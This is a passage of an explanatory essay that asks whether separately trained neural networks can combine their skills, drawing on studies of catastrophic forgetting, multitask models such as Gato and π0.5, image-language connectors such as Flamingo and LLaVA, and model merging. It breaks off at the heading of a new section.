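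"Catastrophic" may also overstate what the network lost. When Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment, the average number of old sums answered correctly fell from 16 out of 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the new sums and 2.8 after five. They then retrained the network on the old sums together with a new set involving 3s. Its score on the old sums rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and 97.5% in five, and over the longer run it relearned them faster than it learned the 3s. When they trained a fresh network on both sets from the start, neither set was easier to learn, so the first network's weights must have kept some trace of the old skill. Hetherington and Seidenberg blame the rigid training schedule, which is quite unlike how children learn. French adds that later researchers found cases where the forgetting was deeper.

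People forget more gradually than simple networks do. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example), then slowly lost those pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. But French also describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a signal, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. The rats were no quicker to make the second change than the first, as if they had kept nothing from the original training. Rats that had learned both delays during the same period could later switch between them rapidly. If French's reading is right, some animals also forget this way, and the order of training matters for them much as it does for a simple network.

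### What remains when nothing is forgotten

Separate training in the strict sense causes no forgetting, because training a second network leaves the first one untouched. One might expect the two networks together to know everything that a jointly trained network knows. In the two-weight example they do. If a is the output of the model trained on task A and b the output of the model trained on task B, then

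−a + (4/3)b

gives 2 on task A and 3 on task B. Someone with examples of both tasks could find this formula without changing either model.

Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, tested whether this holds for real image networks and found that something is still missing. They trained a network in stages and saved a copy after each one, so later training could not damage what the network had learned by that stage. Then they joined the copies' internal codes and trained a simple read-out on top. This is close to separate training, except that each copy started from the weights of the one before.

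One of their experiments required two skills at once. The network first learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits in clean images, then to tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9) in images with random noise. The test was to tell odd from even in noisy images. The saved copies did better than a network trained on one task and then the other, but worse than networks trained on both tasks together. The jointly trained networks hadn't practiced the combination, because neither task's training examples included it, although the read-out on top did receive some training of its own. The experiment is very small, but it tests premise 3 about as directly as possible and supports it.

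Their explanation is that networks tend to learn the simplest features that do the job. A network trained only on clean digits can classify them without features that survive noise, so it never develops those features, and retaining everything it learned would not supply them. The two-weight model has no features to leave out, so a read-out could repair it completely.

Hess and colleagues also measured the effect on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of things. They divided the photographs at random into four batches, so the task stayed the same and only the timing of the data changed. A network that learned from one batch after another scored 64.6%. The saved copies together scored 70.4%, and a network that always trained on every batch so far scored 74.3%. Preventing forgetting closed about 60% of the gap, and seeing the data together accounted for most or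 all of the rest. Keeping the data apart lowered accuracy, but a loss of about four percentage points is much smaller than a complete failure to combine what was learned. The networks were also small by current standards, and Hess and colleagues leave open whether the effect grows or fades in very large ones.

### Do fixed inputs and outputs force a fresh start?

If Sublime's argument is correct, engineers would find it much harder to avoid training skills separately. A network's input and output layers each handle data in one format. The layers just behind the input are specialised too, because the features that distinguish cats from dogs are not the ones a doctor looks for in a scan. If engineers alter this structure, Sublime writes, "the training must basically be done all over again from scratch", and if they alter the inputs they need new training examples as well. On this view, if working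 a tablet took a new kind of input or output, engineers could not teach it to a dog-naming network and could only replace that network with another. Sublime concedes that knowledge from the earlier version "could be re-used", which is hard to reconcile with starting from scratch.

The two-weight model is enough to refute the strong version of the claim. Take the jointly trained weights (3,−1), and add a third input with a weight of zero:

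3x₁ − x₂ + 0x₃

With its new input layer, the model still outputs 2 on task A and 3 on task B, whatever value the new connection receives. A third task, C, has input (1,0,1) and target 4. If the engineer locks the two old weights and trains only the new one, that weight rises to 1 and the model gives the correct output on all three tasks. An engineer can add an output in the same way, by giving it its own weights.

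OpenAI had done something similar on a large scale well before Sublime's article appeared. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the team video game Dota 2. The game's publisher kept adding items and abilities, and OpenAI wanted to give the program more information and more possible actions. Its engineers developed a procedure called surgery to change the network's inputs, actions and size, then resume training with the existing weights, aiming to lose no skill. Between August 2018 and April 2019 they expanded the network from about 44 million weights to about 159 million without restarting training. Engineers have since attached image inputs to language models that were already trained.

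A weaker version of Sublime's claim is still true. A new connection is useless until someone trains it on suitable examples, and careless training can make the network forget earlier tasks again. If the engineer lets all three weights change while training on task C, they end at (3.5, −1, 0.5), and the answers on A and B are each off by a half. Retraining from scratch on everything can avoid this, and engineers have often had good reasons to choose it.

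A fixed interface can still serve many different tasks. A toddler learns to use a tablet with the eyes and fingers she already has. Similarly, a grid of pixels can show a dog, a button or a written sentence, so a network that accepts such a grid doesn't need a different input layer for each.

### Mathematics and habit

When two networks have separate weights and separate losses, the derivative of each loss with respect to the other network's weights is zero, so training doesn't reward either network for being useful to the other. This is mathematically true for networks of any size, including the largest of 2026. When tasks share weights, changing a weight for one task can worsen performance on another. These facts describe what happens when engineers keep the losses separate or train on one task after another, but engineers don't have to do either.

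Storrs and Kriegeskorte observed that networks had so far "tended to live exclusively within a single modality and task", which described what engineers usually built at the time. A modality is a kind of data, such as images or sound. Building a network for one job was often cheaper, and progress was easy to measure because each task had its own collection of examples and its own ranking of results. Developers of the most capable systems have since largely abandoned this approach.

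## Does training one network on many tasks remove the failure?

In his essay for the Cognitive Science Society, Andrew Lampinen accepts that neural networks are inflexible. A person who has learned to win a video game can try to lose it instead, or teach it to a friend, while a network that took 900 hours of play to reach human level can do neither. But he thinks this is because engineers train networks in a simplistic way, and that a different framing of the task, a richer environment and greater scale would help.

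He uses "framing" to mean that engineers could train a network to pick up new skills instead of training it in just one. They might show it a few examples of an unfamiliar category, score its guesses about further examples, and then move on to another category, so that it practises learning quickly.

His evidence on environments is an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained networks to follow instructions such as "get the red horse", then tested them on combinations that never came up in training, such as purple horses. A network that walked up to the object in a simulated world made no mistakes. Another network, which learned from the same instructions but only had to choose between two objects in a still picture, did better than chance but far from perfectly. Since the instructions were identical, a longer list of tasks can't explain the difference.

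His example for scale is the language model GPT-3, which was trained only to predict the next piece of text but could also do some arithmetic and translation.

Lampinen's view implies that a network trained on one very broad task could be more flexible than one trained on eight narrow tasks. Experiments on joint training test premise 3 more directly than they test his view.

### Eight tasks in one network

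Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues at Google ran an early experiment of this kind in *One Model To Learn Them All* (2017). They trained a network called MultiModel on eight tasks at once: recognising speech, labelling photographs, captioning photographs, parsing English sentences (working out their grammatical structure), and translating in both directions between English and German and between English and French. Small input networks converted images, sound and text into a common internal code. A large shared body did most of the computing, and small output networks converted the result into words or labels. Because the same English sentence might need parsing or translating, the output always began with a command such as "To-Parse-Tree".

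They also trained the same design on single tasks. The scores are for individual labels or pieces of text, not for whole sentences.

| Task | Trained alone | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs | 67% | 66% |
| English to German | 71% | 72% |
| Recognising speech | 23% | 41% |
| Parsing | 97% | 98% |

Joint training made almost no difference to tasks with plenty of examples and helped most where examples were scarce. The parsing score understates the gain, because one wrong piece makes the whole parse wrong. Trained on parsing alone, the network got 11.7% of sentences entirely right. Adding only the photographs raised this to 12.7%, and adding all the tasks raised it to 14.5%. In *MultiModel*, a report on their own work for Google, Kaiser and Gomez (2017) say they were surprised that pictures could help with a language task. They suspect that the two tasks share some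 basic computations. That may be right, but a gain of one percentage point is weak evidence for it.

The joint network was also larger than the single-task networks, which might explain some of the improvement in speech. Parts of the network send each input to a few specialised sub-networks chosen from a pool. This pool held 240 sub-networks in the joint network but 60 in each single-task network. MultiModel fell well short of the best specialised systems of its day. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 86% of photographs, against 95% for the best system, though Kaiser and colleagues had done little tuning. They didn't test whether the network could do a job that combined its tasks in a new way.

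### Turning everything into one sequence

MultiModel needed input and output networks designed for each kind of data. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, which needed much less of this custom design. A single network with about 1.2 billion weights learned 604 tasks, including captioning photographs, holding a conversation, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Like a language model, it predicted the next item in a sequence, but the items could be things other than words.

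Gato's software splits text into words and word fragments and gives each a number from 0 to 31,999. Button presses are already whole numbers. The software scales continuous quantities, such as the angle of a robot's joint, to between −1 and 1. It then divides this range into 1,024 equal steps numbered from 32,000 to 33,023, so a scaled value of 0.3 becomes 32,665. It cuts images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and orders them from left to right and top to bottom.

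The network then converts every number and every square into a list of values of the same length, so the same layers can process a square showing fur, the word "dog" and a movement of the arm. At each moment the sequence contains what the agent observes, then a separator, then what it does. Using a tablet could fit this format without new components: the words of an instruction, the squares of the screen, a separator, the numbers for a swipe, the squares of the next screen, and so on.

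In training, the network gives a probability to each possible next item, and the loss is

loss = −Σ mₗ log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

where sₗ is the item at position l. The switch mₗ is 1 for words and actions, and 0 for images and other observations, which Gato did not have to predict. If the network gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 and the correct action a probability of 0.8, those two items add about 0.69 and 0.22 to the loss. Both errors go into one sum and change one set of weights, so this is joint training in the strict sense, with hundreds of tasks instead of two.

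### What Gato gained and lost

Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the score of an expert program. That breadth is impressive, though 50 is a modest standard. Gato matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games, but when Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, it did so at 44. Joint training therefore seems to have made Gato worse at Atari. Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training examples, and the other tasks used the same weights. Reed and colleagues expected a bigger network to close the gap, and in their tests larger versions of Gato did consistently better. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

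Gato also depended a good deal on programs trained separately. Most of its examples of games and simulated control were recordings of specialist programs that had already solved those tasks.

Reed and colleagues tested transfer by withholding four tasks from a smaller version of Gato. They trained copies of it on different selections of data, fine-tuned each copy on a few demonstrations of a withheld task, and compared them with a network that had no earlier training. On two control tasks without images, swinging up a pole on a cart and a robot assembly task, earlier training on all the remaining data worked best. Earlier training on only pictures and text did not help with the pole and made the assembly task worse. It did help with gathering apples in a simulated 3D world, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural. In the Atari game Boxing, the network with no earlier training seemed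 to beat all the others. Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data.

Their most striking result came from the robot arm. In all of Gato's stacking data, the arm put a red block on a blue one. After they fine-tuned Gato on 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, it succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. A gap that large is good evidence of transfer, though the comparison slightly favours Gato because its fine-tuning also included some simulated demonstrations of the new task. But 500 demonstrations is a lot for what a person would see as a change of colours.

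### Sight, sound and language

Large companies now routinely train one model on text, images and sound. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, by Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), contains an unusually careful test of whether this weakens performance. It compares a text model, a vision model and a multimodal model that also learned from sound, all the same size and from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers matched the text and image data, the training schedule and the amount of computing.

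The multimodal model scored higher than the text model on seven of 13 text tests, lower on five and the same on one, mostly with differences of less than a point. It beat the vision model on nine of 12 visual tests. From these and other internal company results, Xu and colleagues conclude that adding images and sound does not harm language, and that text substantially improves vision and hearing. They found no measurable gain in language from adding images or sound. A network trained on millions of sentences about dogs may learn little more from pictures of them that would help on a written test. Xu and colleagues could afford to run the full comparison at only one model size.

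Later models fit this picture, though less neatly. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes its larger multimodal model as level with its text-only counterpart, but the multimodal model scores lower on ten of 12 tests. Most gaps are two points or less, but on one test with long documents it scores 57 against 62. By September, the model in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) was slightly ahead of its counterpart on a set of software-engineering problems, 63.3 to 62.5. These comparisons are between finished products, whose training may differ in other ways.

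*Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that further training on written reasoning problems also improved a model's reasoning about sound and video, by about two points more on average than a full course of audio-visual training did. The same training made the model worse at perceiving sounds and images.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Premise 1 is partly about fingers, so the most relevant experiments add movement. Robot makers now often build vision-language-action models by taking a network trained on images and text from the web and teaching it to produce movements as well. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The goal was for wheeled robots with two arms to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

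The training data included about 400 hours of recordings of such robots at work in about 100 homes, but these supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from arms fixed in place in other homes, many kinds of robot in laboratories, web images with captions or questions, and exercises in naming the next step of a chore ("pick up the pillow"). In use, the model first produces the next step in words and then the movements to carry it out. In three real homes it consistently managed chores such as putting dishes in the sink, though it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

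The researchers then retrained the model without one source of data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports how often the robot succeeded when someone asked it to put away a particular object.

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| No fixed robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

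The full model did better with the unfamiliar objects, presumably because they happened to be easier to handle, so the useful comparison is down each column. Web data made no real difference with familiar objects but added 20 points with unfamiliar ones. Web captions don't show a robot how to move its gripper, so the gain came from the model having a better idea of which object the words referred to and using this to decide what to pick up. One network was therefore combining recognition, language and movement. On whole cleaning jobs, however, leaving out the web data made no statistically significant difference.

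Removing a source also removes examples, so the table can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Black and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the number of homes from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of different examples the same. Performance generally rose with the number of homes. With 104, the robot did about as well in the test homes as a version that had trained in them. They also trained two models on household recordings alone. Both did much worse, including the one whose recordings came from the test homes, so for these chores practising other tasks on other robots helped more than practising in the test homes.

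Training the robot to name its next step in words improved its movements even when it skipped the naming in use. A version trained this way that went straight to the movements came second only to the full model, while a version that had never learned to name steps did significantly worse. The version that relied on GPT-4, a separately trained language model, to choose the steps did worst.

A larger study at the Toyota Research Institute had mostly similar results. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained 89 versions of a robot model and tested them in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. Adding images with language, or recordings of other robots, to the training data made the models better at new tasks and at following instructions, but made no significant difference on tasks they had trained on. Some of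 the new tasks recombined parts of learned ones. For example, after learning to put one object on a plate and another in a bowl, the robot had to put the first object in the bowl. With all the useful sources combined, the model succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at new simulated tasks.

This doesn't conflict with the finding that other robots' data helped π0.5 with familiar objects too, because every π0.5 test took place in an unfamiliar room.

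Lin and colleagues also found that training a model first on patterns of movement extracted from videos seemed to help with new tasks, but the advantage vanished when they gave the comparison model plenty of data and computing as well. At least some of the advantage had therefore probably come from the extra computing. Other studies of joint training may contain similar gains that nobody has checked.

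Training only on robot data also destroyed the model's ability to produce language, which it had at the start. Keeping images and language in the training data preserved this ability. So joint training helps partly by preventing catastrophic forgetting.

As Lampinen would expect, scale matters too. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that videos of people doing chores helped a robot only after its earlier training had covered enough places, tasks and types of robot. The videos then nearly doubled the robot's performance in situations that appeared only in them. A small experiment that finds no transfer, like Gato's with Boxing, may therefore be weak evidence about a larger network.

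### Tasks that get in each other's way

Training on an extra task sometimes makes a network worse, which researchers call negative transfer. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists three usual causes. The tasks may need different internal codes, one task may have so many examples that it dominates training, or the tasks may push the same weights in opposite directions. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) argues that related tasks can use the same stored information, while unrelated tasks compete for storage space. This fits Gato's loss of 21 Atari games and explains why a bigger network might have avoided it.

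Tasks that look closely related can still interfere with one another when a network learns them together. *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned to detect mental health problems, emotions and positive or negative sentiment in text, all at once. The simpler tasks dominated the training, and the model's score on mental health problems, the hardest of the three, fell to 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.774 on sentiment even though it failed to recognise any of the positive texts.

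The damage is usually milder and harder to see. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained on several subjects with one trained only on mathematics, using 30 competition problems and 64 attempts at each. The broader model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on three. The paper reports this as a small net benefit, but a split of 16 to 11 could easily be due to chance.

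Engineers can prevent some conflicts by giving the network more information. A robot company might have recordings of the same chore done quickly, slowly and badly. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained on such a mixture tends to average the different ways of doing the chore and ends up doing it poorly, much as the two-weight model settled on 2.5 when the best value was 2 for one task and 3 for another. To prevent this in a successor to π0.5, the researchers labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they use the model, they ask it for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. The labels also made failed attempts useful as training data.

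Another remedy is to train parts of the network somewhat separately again. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports that learning to predict actions can erode what a model already knows about objects and words. In π0.7, the part that produces the final movements uses the main network's internal values, but the derivative of its loss with respect to the main network's weights is set to zero, so its errors do not change those weights. A zero derivative is also the condition that is supposed to stop separately trained skills from combining. The main network learns about movement through a different loss, in which it predicts actions as items in a sequence. Ai and colleagues adopted this arrangement because it makes training more stable. Lin and colleagues found no benefit from that sort of action prediction in their own models, though they think it might help with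 much more robot data.

Training one network on tasks that look very different doesn't always cause interference. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) found no significant drop in performance from training one model on data from several robot bodies rather than on each body's data separately.

Training specialists first sometimes works better than training one network on every task from the start. *SEAgent* (2025) describes an agent that operates computer programs. A single model trained on all the programs from the start did worse than specialists trained on one program each. The researchers then trained a single model on the specialists' successful attempts, followed by further training on all the programs, and it beat the specialists' combined performance. This suggests that skills learned separately can still be combined later.

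### Skills that share a network but don't help each other

Joint training gave one network many skills, and it helped the network handle unfamiliar objects and instructions when some of the training data contained the knowledge it needed. But joint training doesn't ensure that a network will use one skill to help with another.

*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) gives a small but clear example. The researchers taught a model two tasks about pictures of blocks, each with its own set of pictures, then tested it on the first task with the second set. The model could still do both tasks as taught, apart from some trouble with the format of its answers, but it failed on the new pairing. It had learned the tasks one after the other, so this is weaker evidence against joint training than it first appears. In Hess and colleagues' experiment with noisy digits,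 networks that learned both tasks together handled an unpractised combination fairly well.

Later work by Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, *Latent learning* (2025), gives a reason why even thorough joint training might not be enough. A model that learns the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" in training can say whom Plato taught, but it may fail when asked who taught Aristotle. This can happen even though it has learned to answer that kind of question about other people and can answer this one when the sentence is in its input. More generally, a network that meets some information x while doing task t, and learns a different task t′ from other examples, often can't apply t′ to x, because training stored x in a form that suited t.

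Rats do better than this. In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place, because they had learned where the food and water were before they needed either.

Lampinen and colleagues got better results by adding a memory that puts the original experience back into the network's input, where in-context learning can use it for the new task. The memory was idealised and always retrieved a relevant experience, so the experiment shows how much good retrieval would help, but not how to build it. The result also changes the explanation in Lampinen's earlier essay, because part of the inflexibility now seems to come from how networks store what they learn in their weights. Training on more tasks would not necessarily change that.

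## Can separately trained networks be joined afterwards?

SEAgent combines separately learned skills by training another model. Engineers can also connect the trained networks directly, often leaving most of their weights unchanged. How well the connected system works is a direct test of premise 3.

### Connecting an image network to a language model

Like Gato, a language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. An image network also produces lists of numbers, usually one for each small part of the picture. But its lists may have a different length, and they encode information in a way the language model wasn't trained on.

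The usual solution is a small extra layer between the two networks, called a connector. In its simplest form it computes

h = Wz

where z is a list from the image network, W is a grid of adjustable weights and h is a list in the language model's format. Each number in h is a weighted sum of the numbers in z. This can repair the mismatches between separately trained networks described earlier. If a hidden unit sends 4 where the next network needs 2, a weight of 0.5 corrects it, and if two units have swapped places, W can swap them back.

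Engineers train W on captioned pictures. They put the lists h into the language model's input before the caption, as if the lists were words, and calculate the loss from the probability the model gives to the caption. Backpropagation can carry the error back through the language model to W without changing the language model's own weights.

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) kept an image network and a language model with 6 billion weights fixed and trained only this simple layer between them. For one image network, the layer turned lists of 3,072 numbers into lists of 4,096, which takes about 12.6 million weights, or 0.2% as many as the language model has. The joined system captioned pictures and answered questions about them roughly as well as similar systems whose original networks had also received further training.

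They compared three image networks trained with different amounts of language. CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, another network to sort pictures into named categories, and BEIT only to fill in hidden parts of pictures. All three conveyed properties such as whether an animal was large or small. With BEIT, however, the language model had trouble naming the exact kind of thing, such as a hippo rather than an elephant. Filling in hidden parts may not require a network to separate those categories, just as Hess and colleagues' network didn't need features that survive noise. The connection with BEIT worked only partly, and it is a better test of joining separately trained networks than the one with CLIP, which had already learned from language.

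### Frozen, Flamingo and LLaVA

Three systems from 2021 to 2023 made this approach well known. They differ in which parts existed beforehand and which parts the engineers trained.

| System | Weights kept fixed | Weights trained for the joined system |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen (2021) | language model, 7 billion | a new image network |
| Flamingo (2022) | language model, 70 billion; image network, 435 million | about 10 billion new connecting weights |
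| LLaVA (2023) | image network | a connector, then the connector and the language model |

Frozen only partly counts as joining separately trained networks, because its image network was new. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick et al., 2021) describes training on about three million captioned pictures, with the language model's errors used to adjust the image network. The image network turned each picture into two lists of numbers, which took up the space of two word fragments in the language model's input. Although this training consisted only of captioning, the system could answer some questions about photographs. It got 29.5% right on a standard test called VQAv2, and 38.2% when its input included four worked examples. Letting the language model's weights change as well reduced these scores to 24.0% and 29.2%.

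Most of that success came from guessing. A version trained with blacked-out pictures still scored 26.2%, or 33.3% with four examples, so the pictures added only three to five percentage points. In a more interesting, hand-picked example, the system was shown a picture of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, and it named the Wright brothers. The training captions used general words like "person" instead of names, so the language model must have learned that fact from text. The answer therefore combined recognition from one network with knowledge from the other, which the captions had not trained the system to do.

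In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) joined two finished networks on a much larger scale. They inserted new layers at intervals among the language model's own, so that information from the picture could enter at several depths. They multiplied each new layer's output by a number that started at zero, so at first the joined model behaved exactly like the original language model. The two-weight model likewise behaved as before when it gained a third input with a weight of zero.

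Flamingo scored 63.1% on VQAv2 with four worked examples and 67.6% with 32. The best system fine-tuned for that test scored 80.2%, but on six of 16 tasks Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned systems without any fine-tuning of its own. In a smaller version, letting the language model's weights change lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 62.7, which Alayrac and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting. Starting with an untrained language model lowered it to 57.8. So Flamingo did better when the engineers preserved what the language model had learned separately. Joining the networks still took substantial resources. The connecting weights made up about an eighth of the total, and the largest training run used 1,536 specialised chips for 15 days.

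LLaVA needed far less. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) connected CLIP to a language model with a single grid of weights, W, and first trained only W, on 595,000 captioned pictures. They then trained W and the language model on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about pictures. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object positions, without receiving the pictures. GPT-4 also marked LLaVA's answers to 90 questions about 30 photographs. They earned 85% of the marks it gave to answers based on correct written descriptions, but only 21.5% without the second stage of training. That stage was a rehearsal of the combined job, so LLaVA is weaker evidence than the aeroplane example that a joined system can manage without rehearsal.

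One of LLaVA's mistakes is the sort that the familiar argument would predict. Shown a fridge that contained yogurt and strawberries, it answered "yes" when asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt. It apparently recognised both foods but not how they were related. One mistake can't establish that LLaVA generally fails to combine what it recognises, but it does show that networks can be joined successfully and still combine things incorrectly.

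### Assembled models against models trained together

Most models that handle pictures and text still consist of separately trained parts, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), which argues that this limits how deeply the parts can work together. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) similarly argues against keeping the image network fixed, because it then can't adapt to the language model.

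In the best-known comparison, *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models, some with a separate image network and some that fed pictures almost directly into the main network. For their main comparison, they trained all parts of each model together from scratch. They found no inherent advantage in having a separate image network, and the models without one did slightly better at small sizes. This result is about the models' design and doesn't show whether training the parts separately does any harm.

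In another experiment, they took a language model already trained on more than two trillion word fragments, continued its training on pictures and text, and compared it with a model trained on both together from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion word fragments and pieces of picture, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mixed text with pictures. Training on text first gave the other model a head start and didn't put it at a clear disadvantage later.

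Shukor and colleagues also built models from a trained language model and CLIP. After some fine-tuning, these models scored 54.1% on average if CLIP's weights had stayed fixed, 53.8% if they had changed a hundred times more slowly than the rest, and 43.5% if they had changed at the same rate. So keeping the image network fixed was not the handicap that *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* would lead one to expect, at least in a model of modest size.

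Brown, Hoang and colleagues made a more tightly controlled comparison in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (November 2026). They trained every part themselves from the same pool of data and counted the computing used in both the separate and joint stages. An image network trained separately and then trained further with the language model did about as well as one trained jointly from the start. This was true of all four methods of separate training they tried, including one that used no language. But when the separate stage took 60% of all the computing, the finished model was clearly worse.

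Timing mattered more for the language model. If it trained on text alone for at least the first quarter of its training, it ended up clearly worse at answering questions about pictures, even though the total number of pictures was the same. When Brown and colleagues added vision to a fully trained language model, a new image network trained as part of the combined model also beat a ready-made one, especially at reading text and charts. They suspect that the new network learns features suited to the language model from the start, while the ready-made one has to change features it already has. Separate training therefore lowered accuracy on some kinds of question, but the assembled model could still combine vision with language.

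They disagree with Shukor and colleagues about whether an image network helps. In one of their comparisons, a model with an image network averaged 44.4% on questions about pictures, compared with 39.0% for a model without one. They suggest that Shukor and colleagues missed this difference partly by averaging results on pictures with results on plain text.

### What gets lost at the joint

A connector can discard details that the language model needs. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined three models whose image networks each produced 576 lists per picture. LLaVA's connector passed on all 576, Qwen2.5-VL's merged them into 144, and Idefics2's compressed them into 64. Heavy compression may blur the detail needed to answer a question about, for example, a house number in the corner of a photograph.

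To measure the change, Li and colleagues found the pictures most similar to each picture according to the image network, then checked how many were still the most similar after the connector. About half were in LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about a tenth in Qwen2.5-VL. This reshuffling isn't always harmful. When they used the most similar pictures to find other photographs of the same bird species, the share of successful searches after the connector fell from 22% to 17% in LLaVA and from 31% to 25% in Idefics2, but rose from 12% to 26% in Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL's image network had continued training along with the rest of the model, so its connector may have rearranged the information into a more useful form.

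They also trained a network to reconstruct the original lists from the connector's output. Where the reconstruction was poor, the connector had probably lost information. LLaVA wrongly answered "18" when asked "What is the fifth number?" about one picture, and several of the worst-reconstructed squares were those that showed the right answer. Across their tests, such losses tended to coincide with wrong answers.

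Visual mistakes can also start outside the connector. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that a language model can fail at simple visual tasks even when the image network has supplied adequate information. To attribute a mistake to the connector, a tester therefore has to check what the connector passed on as well as whether the final answer was wrong.

### Averaging the weights of specialists

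If two models have the same structure, engineers can combine them without a connector, by averaging their weights. Averaging spoiled both tasks in the two-weight example, but it works better when both models are fine-tuned copies of one base model. This is partly because, as *Model Merging* (2026) explains, the base model's training has largely fixed which unit does what. Without a shared base model, the two models' units may be in different orders, and averaging would then mix unrelated weights.

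To merge two such specialists, engineers subtract the base model's weights from each, average the changes, usually scale the result, and add it back to the base. Suppose fine-tuning raised a certain weight by 3 in one specialist and lowered it by 1 in the other. The average change is +1, which suits neither. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure this interference as the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change:

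(3² + (−1)²)/2 − 1² = 4

If both specialists had changed the weight by the same amount, the interference would be zero.

Merging can produce new combinations. *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (2024) describes users merging an image generator tuned to a Lego style with one tuned to cute cats to get cats made of Lego. *LoRA Soups* (2024) tested merging on tasks that need two skills. For example, to answer questions about a product, it merged a model fine-tuned on manuals with one fine-tuned to answer questions. The merged models did better than models trained on a mix of both datasets. This is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts, though the fine-tuned models shared a base model and the study covered only pairs of skills.

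Other merges perform far worse than the base model. This happened in seven of the 22 that Lee and colleagues examined, including one that combined a mathematics specialist with a coding specialist.

| Model | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 84% | 54% | 34% |
| Coding specialist | 82% | 41% | 60% |
| Plain average | 22% | 6% | 13% |
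| Repaired average | 81% | 30% | 51% |

Their repair shrinks every averaged change and removes the small ones, cutting more in layers with more interference. It prevented a collapse in school mathematics, which both specialists could already do. But the repaired model scored below both specialists on harder mathematics and remained below the coding specialist on programming. An interference score calculated before merging flagged five of the seven bad merges and none of the 15 harmless ones.

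Adding more skills makes merging harder. *Merge to Learn* (2024) reports that merging science, coding and safety skills into one model caused a large drop in science performance, most likely because the changes for coding and safety interfered with each other. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns of problems when merging many models, or models with very different tasks or fine-tuning settings. Averaging also can't connect a dog recogniser to a chatbot, because image networks and language models with different structures can't be averaged together.

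### Joining programs through text

A language model can also use another program as a tool, without exchanging internal codes. It writes a request, ordinary software passes the request to the program, and the result is added to the language model's input as text. To find a dog in photographs on a tablet, the language model could send each photograph to a recognition program and then, depending on the reply, call another program to swipe or write a remark about the dog. Liu and colleagues list Visual ChatGPT, MM-REACT, VisProg and ViperGPT among the early systems that coordinated several models in roughly this way. The parts don't need to be trained together, because the language model can use the replies through in-context learning.

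The drawback is that the networks can share only what fits in their messages. If a recognition program returns "a dog on a sofa", the language model has no information about whether the dog is asleep. Sending another request helps only if the program can answer it. On a set of school science questions, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4, working from text alone, got 82.7% right, and that many of its failures occurred because it lacked the pictures. LLaVA got 90.9%. When the two disagreed, the researchers gave GPT-4 both answers and had it produce a final one, which raised the score to 92.5%. The two separately trained systems thus did better together than either did alone, although only text passed between them.

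Text can be a poorer way to connect two programs when one has to direct the other's movements. This may be why the household robot π0.5 did worst when GPT-4 chose its steps. GPT-4 had not learned from the robot's data which steps the robot could carry out.

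## Can today's systems recognise a dog, talk about it and use a tablet in one task?

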